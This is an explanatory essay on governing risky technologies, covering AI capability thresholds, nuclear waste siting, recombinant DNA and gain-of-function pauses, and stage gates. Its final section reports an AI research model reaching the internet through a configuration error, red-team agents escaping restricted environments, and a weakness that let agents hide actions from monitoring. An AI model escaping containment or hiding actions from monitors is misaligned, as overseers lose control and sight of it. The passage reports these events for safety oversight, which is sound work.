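- **Spread:** 18 to 45, from sampling error
- **Assessment:** probably too low, because participants had only two weeks
- **Pedigree:** proxy 1, empirical basis 3, method 3, validation 0

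The evidence is direct and the method is sound, so those scores are good. The proxy score is poor because one laboratory task is only loosely related to making a weapon, and the validation score is zero because nobody has compared the result with independent data. If the company only wanted to know how novices perform on this task, the proxy score would be 4. The same number can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, which a confidence interval doesn't show.

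In the early 2000s, the Dutch environmental assessment agency included NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty. The pedigree scores still depend on somebody's judgement. Analysts should report them separately, because an average would hide a score of zero. Decision-makers using NUSAP must also decide for themselves how good the evidence has to be.

### Capability thresholds for AI

AI developers' capability thresholds are also qualitative ratings, because each one describes a dangerous ability in words. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.

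| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a level | A described ability, such as significant help with known weapons | "High": could amplify existing routes to severe harm. "Critical": could open new ones | "Critical capability levels" for severe threats, with lower "tracked" levels since April 2026 |
| Who judges | The company, in published risk reports, with some outside review | An internal advisory group recommends and company leaders decide | An internal governance body |
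| If evidence is missing | Developers should have to make a strong argument for safety | The company may act on a level it can't rule out | Early-warning tests and early safeguards leave a margin |
| What follows | Filters, access controls and security, which become stricter at higher thresholds | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | Safeguards and a reviewed safety case before wide release |

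The wording of Anthropic's thresholds leaves a lot to interpretation. One threshold, for AI that automates AI research, applies if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Despite the precise-looking numbers, somebody still has to decide how fast progress would have been otherwise and what counts as plausible.

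Outsiders have limited power over these decisions. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This arrangement provides more independence than the Nano Risk Framework required, but the company still runs the tests and writes the reports.

### Acting on a level that nobody can rule out

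OpenAI faced the problem of missing evidence in August 2026 with an unreleased model called Astra. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on early tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

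At first, OpenAI treated Astra largely as if it had reached Critical, without saying that it had. It isolated the test environments, strengthened protection of the model's weights, monitored Astra for risky actions, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI formally placed the model at Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*. Other developers had made similar choices. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

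This is stricter than the CB Nanotool's 75% rule, since the company applied much of the protection meant for a confirmed result to a doubtful one. But a laboratory can look up the Nanotool's score for an unknown in advance, while nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much doubt is enough to trigger the protections. No finite set of tests can rule out an ability, so someone at the company has to decide which doubts are serious. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the framework in 2025 for not specifying a level of assurance.

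"Cannot rule out" can also mean that a model did alarmingly well on good tests or that the company had no good tests. A pedigree for the main results would show which is the case, and developers could easily add one to the reports they already publish.

What a company does at a given risk level can also depend on its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic similarly says it can't commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if others ignore them. This has some logic, because a second model adds less danger if attackers already have the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. In control banding, a laboratory can't justify removing its fume hood by pointing to a neighbouring laboratory's bad ventilation.

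### Which weaknesses of risk matrices remain

Cox's reversal comes from combining two ratings. A capability threshold has only one scale, so a model can't drop to a lower level by becoming more capable. This is an advantage, but it comes from leaving out how many people will misuse the model.

Suppose a model below the threshold raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points, and 1,000 attackers download it, causing 20 extra successful attacks. A model above the threshold raises the chance by 20 percentage points, but safeguards keep out all but five attackers, so only one extra attack succeeds. The levels are still useful for deciding which model needs safeguards, but a regulator who used them to rank the two models by risk would get the order wrong.

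The levels are also coarse. A model that barely reaches OpenAI's High level gets the same label as one that falls just short of Critical. In 2025 OpenAI also dropped its Low and Medium levels, so its framework no longer distinguishes between models below High. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* describes this as a drawback, because the lower levels had helped people compare models. But it says they no longer affected decisions, since every capable model would be at least Medium and OpenAI could release Medium models anyway. Google DeepMind's tracked levels show a better reason to add a category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that they trigger assessment and safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

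Cox also warned that two people can give the same risk opposite ratings. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge whether a developer's argument is adequate.

In their frameworks, AI developers mostly assess each type of danger separately. The CB Nanotool partly avoids this weakness by adding up its scores, so several moderate hazards can together require strong protection. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points out that AI developers have no explicit triggers for harm that crosses from one type of danger to another. For example, a model might fall below the thresholds for both cyberattacks and biological weapons and still help someone hack the safety systems of a laboratory that stores dangerous viruses.

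## Weighing options and choosing sites with stakeholders

A capability threshold covers one danger at a time. It doesn't account for what people would lose if the company held the model back, or for other ways of releasing it. Multi-criteria analysis lets people compare such options by scoring each one on several criteria and combining the scores using explicit weights. Britain used it to decide what to do with nuclear waste, where the options differ in safety, cost and how much work they leave to future generations.

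### How scores and weights combine

An analysis usually has six steps:

1. List the options.
2. Agree on the criteria.
3. Score each option on each criterion, for example from 0 to 100, and write down what 0 and 100 mean.
4. Give each criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
5. For each option, multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
6. Change the scores and weights to see whether the ranking changes.

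Suppose a government has to choose between burying waste deep underground and keeping it in guarded stores. Disposal scores 80 for safety and 20 for reversibility, and storage scores 40 and 90. If *w* is the weight on safety, the totals are:

Disposal: 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

Storage: 40*w* + 90(1 − *w*)

Disposal scores higher than storage only if *w*, the weight given to safety, is more than 7/11, or about 64%. A minister who gives safety 70% of the weight therefore prefers disposal, by 62 points to 55, while a colleague who gives it 50% prefers storage, by 65 to 50. They accept the same scores, so they disagree only about values, which technical evidence can't settle. But the scores themselves are about facts, and new evidence could change them. If engineers show that the stores should score 60 for safety, disposal needs a weight of about 78% to win, and the minister who preferred disposal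 should switch to storage.

The weights only make sense together with the scoring scales. Someone buying a car may care a lot about cost, but if the available cars all cost about the same, cost shouldn't affect the choice much. Analysts therefore use "swing weighting", in which people judge how much the difference between the top and bottom of each scale matters to them.

Adding up the scores also lets a very good result on one criterion make up for a terrible one on another. If nobody would accept a result below some minimum, analysts should rule out the options that miss it before scoring the rest. A Florida power company did this in 1989 when looking for a site for a coal-fired plant. According to the National Research Council, the company cut 172 possible areas to 61, then 21, then 6, and finally to one preferred site and two alternatives. An advisory group of community leaders proposed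 some of the criteria and weights, and the company's staff moved their judgements closer to the group's.

### Britain's waste committee

By 2003 the British government had tried for three decades, without success, to find a permanent site for its most dangerous nuclear waste. In the latest attempt, Nirex, the industry's waste body, wanted to build an underground laboratory near Sellafield, a large nuclear site in Cumbria. It used multi-criteria analysis to help choose where to investigate, as the decision analyst Larry Phillips explained to the public inquiry in *Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Recommending Sites to be Investigated for Their Suitability*. The government rejected the laboratory in 1997.

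In November 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again and recommend a solution that would also "inspire public confidence". Its final report, *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006), describes how the committee reached its advice on about 478,000 cubic metres of waste.

The committee began with a list of 15 options, which included firing the waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. It eliminated most of them, for example because they would break international treaties or because there was no proof that they would work. The main options left were long-term storage, geological disposal and "phased" disposal, in which a repository stays open for up to 300 years so that people can get the waste back. The committee also considered shallow burial for waste from dismantled reactors. After the public asked for less transport and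 better protection against terrorists, the committee divided these options into 14 variants.

Specialists then scored the variants on criteria that the committee had developed with the public and stakeholders. Before setting the weights, the committee heard from citizens' panels, stakeholder meetings, 15 schools and several thousand people who used a discussion guide. It set the weights itself, in public, with guidance from Phillips. Security and public safety over the next 300 years each received 23.3% of the weight. Flexibility and the burden on future generations each received 16%, and five other criteria shared the rest.

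Disposal scored higher than storage for most types of waste, and the result was fairly stable. Storage would have scored higher only if flexibility had received about 35% of the weight. The committee also tried a combination of scores and weights that reflected the concerns of environmental groups. Disposal still ranked first, though underground stores near the existing sites scored almost as high. For uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel, small changes in the weights would have put storage first.

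CoRWM's experience also shows how hard it is to keep facts and values apart. Specialists gave disposal a good score for reducing the burden on future generations. At least one committee member objected that a leaking repository would also be a burden, and that better stores could reduce the burden of storage. Phased disposal did well because the specialists considered it very flexible, but most members doubted that anyone would ever dig the waste up again. Both disagreements were about the scores, so a critic who looked only at the weights would have missed them.

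The calculation also left out long-term safety. The committee couldn't fairly compare a temporary store with a permanent repository over hundreds of thousands of years, so it scored safety only for the first 300 years and examined the longer term separately. The totals therefore didn't measure whether the rock would hold the waste for as long as it stayed dangerous, which was the main scientific question about disposal. The committee also left cost out of the main calculation because the estimates were very uncertain.

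Partly for this reason, committee members compared the options as a whole, discussed ethics and long-term safety, and checked their preferences against the scores, rather than just adopting the option with the highest total. In July 2006 they recommended geological disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready. They also recommended that the repository go to a community that volunteered, and that communities get money to take part and the right to withdraw up to an agreed point. Members disagreed on whether a host community should be able to choose phased disposal, and they recorded this in the report.

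### Did the committee neglect science?

The strongest criticism came from the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee. Its report *Radioactive Waste Management* (2004) called it astonishing that the government had told CoRWM to start from "a blank sheet of paper", since several authoritative reports had already favoured underground storage or disposal. The committee thought CoRWM had too little technical expertise and spent too much time on methods of consultation. It also doubted that the public would accept any solution in the abstract, because most people take an interest only when officials name a site.

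Two former CoRWM members agreed about the science. Baverstock and Ball (2005), in *The UK Committee on Radioactive Waste Management*, argued that the committee had pursued public confidence at the expense of recruiting the best experts, which would eventually undermine that confidence. According to Times Higher Education's *Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn*, the government dismissed Keith Baverstock, saying he had contributed too little, and David Ball resigned because he believed Baverstock was being victimised for speaking out.

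In response to some of this, CoRWM added independent members to a group that checked the quality of its technical work and, according to Physics World, eventually consulted more than 200 technical experts. But few environmental groups took part in scoring safety, and CoRWM admitted that this may have made the specialists look more united than they otherwise would have.

The Royal Society's *The long-term management of radioactive waste* (2006) raised a different objection, pointing out that the options were not really alternatives, because any country that wants a repository has to store its waste for decades first. It recommended looking at Canada, where the national waste organisation had compared three options and then proposed a fourth that combined them in stages. CoRWM's final advice did combine storage with disposal. The Royal Society welcomed the draft but asked for a fuller scientific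 explanation.

The peers had already recommended underground disposal in 1999, so they could fairly ask what CoRWM had added. Its main contribution was its advice on how to find a site, since the technical answer had not helped Nirex at Sellafield. *Nuclear risk management on stage* (2009), an account by analysts who had worked on the process, called the recommendations "remarkably well-received". This is some evidence that the consultation helped, although the analysts had an interest in the method.

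### Mapping a disagreement about modified crops

CoRWM had to produce one recommendation, whereas multi-criteria mapping, which Andy Stirling developed, uses similar scores and weights to show how people disagree. Stirling and Sue Mayer of the campaign group GeneWatch UK tried it on a genetically modified crop. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (2001), they argued that regulators' existing procedures neglected many of the possible effects.

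In interviews, 12 prominent people from different sides of the British dispute over genetically modified crops each compared several ways of growing oilseed rape. They included government advisers, scientists, campaigners and people from the food and biotechnology industries. Some of the options used a modified variety under different controls, while others, such as organic farming, did not. Participants could also add their own options.

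Each participant also chose their own criteria, so an ecologist could score effects on wild plants and a farmer could score income. Participants gave each option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on every criterion, explained what the difference between the two depended on, and then weighted the criteria themselves. This produced a chart for each person, with a bar for every option running from its worst total to its best.

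By comparing the 12 charts side by side, a minister can see which options did well from most points of view and which pleased only one group. The charts also show whether someone's ranking depends on an uncertain fact that research could clear up. Averaging them would have been meaningless, because a 70 might describe wildlife on one person's chart and profits on another's.

The comparison with organic farming matters because a regulator usually considers only whether one modified crop is safe enough. Someone who thinks there are better ways to grow food has no chance to say so. As Mayer and Stirling (2004) argued in *GM crops*, experts alone should not decide which questions to ask or which comparisons to make.

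Mapping has limits. Twelve people can't represent a country, the organisers choose whom to interview, and a minister who receives 12 different rankings still has to make a decision. Mayer's job at a campaign group could also make industry suspicious of the results, although according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*, industry and a campaign group co-operated on a project in which she and Stirling took part.

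### Who can say no to nuclear waste?

The United States let Congress choose a site, while Finland, Sweden and Canada looked for communities that would agree to host one.

| | How they chose the site | Who could refuse | Independent advice | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Congress chose Yucca Mountain in 1987 | Nevada, but Congress could overrule it | Federal money for Nevada's own studies | No repository for commercial fuel |
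| Finland | A company studied several sites, and one municipality accepted in 2000 | The municipality | Mainly from the national safety authority | Repository built |
| Sweden | A company approached municipalities from 1992 and chose a site in 2009 | The municipality, with a narrow exception | Money from a waste fund for municipalities and environmental groups | Construction began in 2025 |
| Canada | Communities volunteered from 2010, and the waste organisation chose a site in 2024 | The host town and the local First Nation | Money to hire their own experts | Site chosen, with safety licensing still to finish |

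In 1986 the US Department of Energy used multi-criteria analysis to compare five sites. Yucca Mountain came first and Hanford, in Washington State, came last, but the department still put Hanford on its shortlist of three. The following year Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002 and Congress overruled him. The government had spent about $15 billion by the time the Obama administration abandoned the project. Nevada had used some of its federal money to hire independent experts who challenged the government's case, but their advice couldn't make the decision seem fair when the state had no real power to refuse.

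A right to refuse doesn't guarantee a site either, as Britain has found. IEMA (2006) reported that the government accepted CoRWM's main advice in October 2006 and agreed to proceed in stages with clear decision points. In the 2008 white paper *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*, the government promised to choose a site through voluntary partnerships. CoRWM had wanted an independent oversight body, but the government made it an advisory one, which a Lords committee called "watered down", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Scottish Government did not support geological disposal.

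In 2013 two borough councils in west Cumbria voted to continue the search for a repository site, but the county council voted to stop, which ended the search. The government later started a new one. Cooper (2026) reported in *What next for UK’s nuclear waste disposal plans?* that by November 2026 Lincolnshire had withdrawn and only parts of west Cumbria were still under consideration. A repository might open in the 2050s and cost between £20 billion and £53 billion in 2017–18 prices. The final choice must pass a test of local public support. Environmental groups had already left one of the two remaining discussions, according to Cavanagh (2026), *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*.

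So the peers were right that the real opposition would appear when officials named places. The right to withdraw let Lincolnshire leave without a long court battle, as CoRWM intended. But after 20 years Britain has only one candidate area, close to where Nirex failed, and no obvious alternative if residents there say no.

### Were jobs and trust more important than consent?

Familiarity with the nuclear industry, rather than consent, may explain why Finland and Sweden succeeded. They chose Eurajoki and Östhammar, municipalities that already had nuclear power stations and where many residents had worked in the industry or knew someone who had. In the 1990s, voters in two northern Swedish municipalities without reactors rejected further studies.

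Canada is a partial exception. Ignace, the Ontario town that agreed to host the country's repository, has no reactor, but about 77% of those who voted were in favour. In South Bruce, a rival candidate much closer to a large nuclear station, only about 51% were. Nuclear jobs probably make agreement easier, but people can agree without them, although Ignace had other economic reasons to want the project.

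National trust is another explanation. Finns and Swedes tend to trust their public institutions, while many Nevadans remembered decades of nuclear weapons tests. But in the 1980s, protesters in several parts of Sweden opposed the nuclear industry when it drilled test holes without first getting local agreement. The industry made more progress after it began to seek consent. This change within one high-trust country is better evidence for seeking consent than a comparison of Sweden with Nevada, though the industry also changed its technical plans and moved its search towards towns that already had nuclear facilities.

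A third explanation is that fewer parties could veto a site in Finland, where a municipality could agree without a county's permission. In Britain, the county overruled two willing boroughs. In the United States, officials in the county around Yucca Mountain have often supported the repository while the state of Nevada fought it. In Canada, Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because the waste organisation hadn't treated it as a host. Organisers who promise to respect a community's wishes first have to decide who belongs to the community, and that decision can determine whether the community accepts the site.

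With so few countries to compare, nobody can measure how much each of these factors mattered. A credible right to refuse probably helped where residents already had reasons to consider a repository. Choosing a site also required patience, taking 14 years in Canada and 17 in Sweden.

### Choosing how to release an AI model

An AI company could use multi-criteria mapping to decide how to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Offering the model through its own servers would let the company block dangerous requests, while publishing the model's parameters (its internal numbers) would let outside scientists study and adapt it freely.

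Imagine that two people appraise these options. A biosecurity specialist gives 70% of the weight to preventing misuse and 30% to being able to withdraw the model. A university researcher gives 60% to outside research and 40% to preventing misuse. Their lowest and highest totals might be:

| | Through the company's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity specialist | 62 to 83 | 7 to 42 |
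| University researcher | 42 to 62 | 54 to 88 |

The specialist prefers the company's servers even when she compares her worst case for them with her best case for publication. The researcher usually prefers publication, but his ranges for the two options overlap because he is unsure how often people would misuse the published model. Better evidence about misuse could therefore change his mind, but it could change the specialist's only if it fell outside her ranges.

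The discussion might also produce a better option, as it did in Canada. The company could start with a few vetted users, then open the model to the public through its servers, and consider publishing the weights only after seeing how people used the model. Because the company can't take back published weights, a staged release keeps more choices open. However, independent researchers would have to wait for the weights, and they may need the company's permission to study the model in the meantime.

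There is no well-known case of an AI developer or regulator publishing a multi-criteria analysis or mapping of a decision to release a frontier model. Lack of time is not a good reason for this. Although waste siting takes decades, CoRWM's specialists scored its options in a series of workshops in December 2005, and the committee finished its own analysis by the following spring. A mapping needs only a few interviews, and the STEPS Centre, a research group, describes a free web tool for conducting them. A company may, however, be reluctant to show how much weight it gives to its revenue or to beating a competitor.

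Local consent is harder to apply to a model's release, because the release isn't tied to one town. People living near a data centre, though, could reasonably ask for the rights that Swedish municipalities have, including money for their own experts and the power to refuse. They could then decide whether to accept the data centre's noise and its demand for water and electricity, but they couldn't consent on behalf of everyone else whom a model trained there might harm.

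## Pauses, review committees and stage gates

A staged release protects people only if someone can stop it between stages. Scientists and governments have created stopping points in three main ways. A pause halts work for a time, a review committee decides which work may go ahead, and a stage gate lets a project continue only if stated conditions are met. People still have to settle who decides, which questions they consider, and what must happen before work resumes.

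An early attempt failed on all of these points. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission, which he feared would help Germany build a bomb. Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before* recounts that some physicists refused and nobody could make them comply. Soviet physicists noticed the sudden shortage of fission papers in an American journal, took it as a sign that weapons were possible, and pressed their own government harder.

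### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. They usually grew it in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a Stanford biologist, worried that a modified strain might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. Other recombinant DNA work could continue. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, most of those that could depended on public grants, and Berg had promised a meeting within months to decide what to do next.

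About 140 people attended the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Nearly all were life scientists, though journalists watched the discussions. The participants had almost no data on the hazards, so they sorted experiments by apparent danger and matched precautions to each group.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
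| Low | Most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses | Gloves, and air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out |
| High | Organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste |

This resembled the control banding that laboratories later used for nanomaterials. As a second barrier, the participants added the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, an idea the biologist Sydney Brenner championed. US guidelines later required that, for one class of weakened bacteria, no more than one cell in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under natural conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion cells, so a spill could still leave 10,000 survivors. Laboratories therefore still needed safe rooms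 and careful work alongside the weakened bacteria.

Participants also agreed that scientists should not yet do certain experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They recommended that all other work resume under the new precautions.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. They wanted an agreement on safety within four days and probably would not have reached one if they had also debated those subjects. But this meant a group of biologists decided what the public controversy was about. Commercial use also got little attention, although Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months earlier.

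In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines that drew heavily on Asilomar. They applied only to NIH-funded research, so companies could ignore them, though many said they would comply.

Officials soon began to relax the rules. Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists then gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or the approval of a local committee.

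The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition, and biologists' wish to be free of regulation, also drove the relaxation. Both explanations are plausible, since researchers had new evidence and a strong interest in reading it favourably. The system worked because people could loosen or tighten the precautions for one class of experiment without reopening the whole dispute.

### Cambridge sets its own rules

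Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments in a building known for its ants, which opponents feared could carry bacteria outside. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the evening officials announced the federal guidelines. The city council then asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hold off on such experiments while a citizens' board studied them.

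The city chose board members who did no recombinant DNA research. They included a structural engineer, a doctor, a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, all of them residents. They met twice a week through the autumn of 1976, questioned researchers from both universities and staged debates between supporters and opponents. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the council was threatening a complete ban if the board could not agree on acceptable rules. That threat gave the universities a good reason to explain themselves.

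In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the federal ones, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. It also held that scientists should not impose a risk on the public for the sake of knowledge unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The council passed the rules the following month, and they applied to all such research in the city, whoever funded it.

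The board's task was narrow too, because the city asked it only whether the research would endanger public health. Some residents objected to altering living things at all, and neither Asilomar nor Cambridge ruled on that objection. But in Cambridge, residents could argue with the researchers in public, and elected councillors made the decision.

Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Aidinoff and Kaiser credit the ordinance with creating the trust and clear rules that companies needed. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so we can't tell from one city how much the rules helped, but the case shows that strict local rules don't necessarily drive an industry away.

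After the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, Congress made review by local boards a permanent requirement for federally funded research on human subjects. Each board must include at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific.

### Gain-of-function research

In 2011 two research groups, in the Netherlands and the United States, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought such "gain-of-function" experiments could help scientists recognise dangerous viruses in nature. Critics feared that a modified virus would escape and start a pandemic. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on the experiments, but it lasted about a year.

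In 2014 staff at US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects but later exempted ten.

The pause was meant to last until the government had a policy, and officials organised both analysis and deliberation to produce one. They paid the consultancy Gryphon Scientific about $1.1 million for a risk-benefit analysis, commissioned a separate paper on ethics, and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for recommendations. The board met in public, and the National Academies held two large symposia. Most speakers were scientists, officials or security specialists.

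A published dispute had already shown how far apart the estimates could be. The public-health researchers Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby started from records of US high-security laboratories, which suggested about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that one infection with a highly transmissible flu would spread widely at 5% to 60%:

0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 a year

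0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012 a year

By the critics' estimate, one laboratory working for one year would have roughly a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led the Dutch experiments, replied that the records behind this estimate did not describe his laboratory, which had vaccinated staff and extra barriers. He calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a rate more than three million times lower than even the critics' lower figure.

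Fouchier was right that an average can mislead about an unusually careful laboratory. But he got his tiny figure largely by multiplying the effects of separate safeguards, which assumes that they fail independently. Like the two generators with a shared fuel tank, the safeguards can fail together. For example, a tired worker who tears a glove may also forget to report a fever.

Gryphon's analysis could not settle the argument. Its analysts concluded that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would happen, so they mainly compared experiments. These comparisons helped to identify the alterations that would add most to the danger. The analysts assessed benefits qualitatively, because nobody could say how many lives a better understanding of flu would save. And no calculation could determine whether people in countries with no say in the research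 should bear part of its risk.

In 2016 the advisory board recommended extra review for a small group of experiments that could create highly transmissible and virulent germs, and said that some should not go ahead. The government ended the pause in December 2017. After that, a committee at the US health department had to review such proposals before they were funded, and consider whether there was a safer way to answer the research question and whether the work was ethically justified.

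The new process was less open than the debate that had produced it. The department did not name the reviewers, and in the first few years they considered only a handful of projects. They saw a project only if funding staff decided that the policy covered it. NIH staff decided that it did not cover bat coronavirus experiments they were funding in Wuhan, so the committee never saw them. Whatever the origin of covid-19, this shows how an agency can weaken a review committee by referring too few projects to it.

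A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had finished. Officials missed the September 2025 deadline, which prolonged the suspension. Researchers could not end it by showing that their laboratories were safe.

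### Stopping before anyone can do it

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things almost always use the same form of each. Chemists can make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A bacterium built entirely from such molecules would be "mirror life", but nobody can make one yet.

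In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the scientists had previously wanted to build them. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and keep spreading. The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to build one.

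"Confronting risks of mirror life" (2024) recommends that researchers not create mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for such work, unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is less than feared. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. Acting this early also avoids the half of the Collingridge dilemma in which an established technology is expensive to control, because no company yet has a factory or a product to lose.

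The case for stopping early has to rest on inference, because nobody can test an organism that does not exist. Some critics thought the danger was too distant to justify restricting research yet. At meetings in 2025, scientists argued mainly about where to stop. Mirror-image proteins seem harmless on their own. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. A ban on the final step alone might come when dozens of laboratories could already take it, while an earlier ban would give up more of the benefits.

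### A balloon, a hose and five criteria

Stage gates come from product development, where managers review a project at set points and cancel it if it no longer looks worthwhile. British research councils adapted them for SPICE, a project on cooling the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. The researchers planned to hang a hose from a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up it. The physical danger was negligible, but this would have been an early field test of equipment for altering the climate.

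The councils required the team to satisfy five criteria before the test:

1. The team has identified the main risks, and they are manageable and acceptable.
2. The test complies with regulations.
3. The team has explained the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
4. It has described possible future uses and effects, with a way to review them as people learn more.
5. It has a way to find out what the public and stakeholders think of those uses.

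In June 2011 a panel that included natural and social scientists, an engineer and an adviser to an environmental group judged that the team had met the first two criteria but needed to do more on the other three. An ordinary safety review would probably have approved the test at that point. The councils announced the test in September, then postponed it for six months so that the team could do more on those three criteria. Meanwhile, campaign groups called for the test to be cancelled.

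The project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, called off the test in May 2012. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application for similar technology, which two people connected with the project had filed before it was funded. Watson opposed patents on such technology. The project's laboratory and computer work continued.

The gate helped stop the test only indirectly. None of the five criteria mentioned patents, and the panel's role was advisory. But postponing the test gave people time to discover a conflict of interest before the balloon went up, and the criteria had made it legitimate to ask what the experiment was for. Supporters of the research could fairly reply that a harmless test was lost because of worries about something other than the test. Critics wanted to discuss those wider worries because a successful test would have made the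 next one easier to justify.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Stage gates review research at a few fixed points, but researchers make small choices every day that outsiders never see. In the 2000s Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, spent almost three years in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado where researchers grew carbon nanotubes. He met them regularly and asked about their current decisions: what they were trying to do, what they were taking into account, what else they could do and what the results might be.

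Fisher talked through the researchers' options with them but did not tell them what to choose. The researchers sometimes noticed an option they had overlooked, and Fisher recorded changes to materials, equipment and waste handling. A later programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research, placed young social scientists and humanities scholars in about 20 laboratories in several countries, usually for 12 weeks. They reported similar changes and some new research ideas.

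Most of these changes were small, and the people who recorded them had often prompted them. Nobody showed that a laboratory had abandoned a profitable line of work after such a conversation. The arrangement also depends on goodwill. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow, who led a team at a US centre for synthetic biology, could not make anyone act on the answers to his questions. He gave up the role after clashing with the centre's scientists, who he thought had little interest in his work on security.

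### AI developers pause themselves

AI companies began pausing their own work in 2026. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

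This was useful work with a clear purpose, but the public learned of the restart only on 23 October. The day before, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them, whereas the universities in Cambridge had to wait for the city's inspectors and rules.

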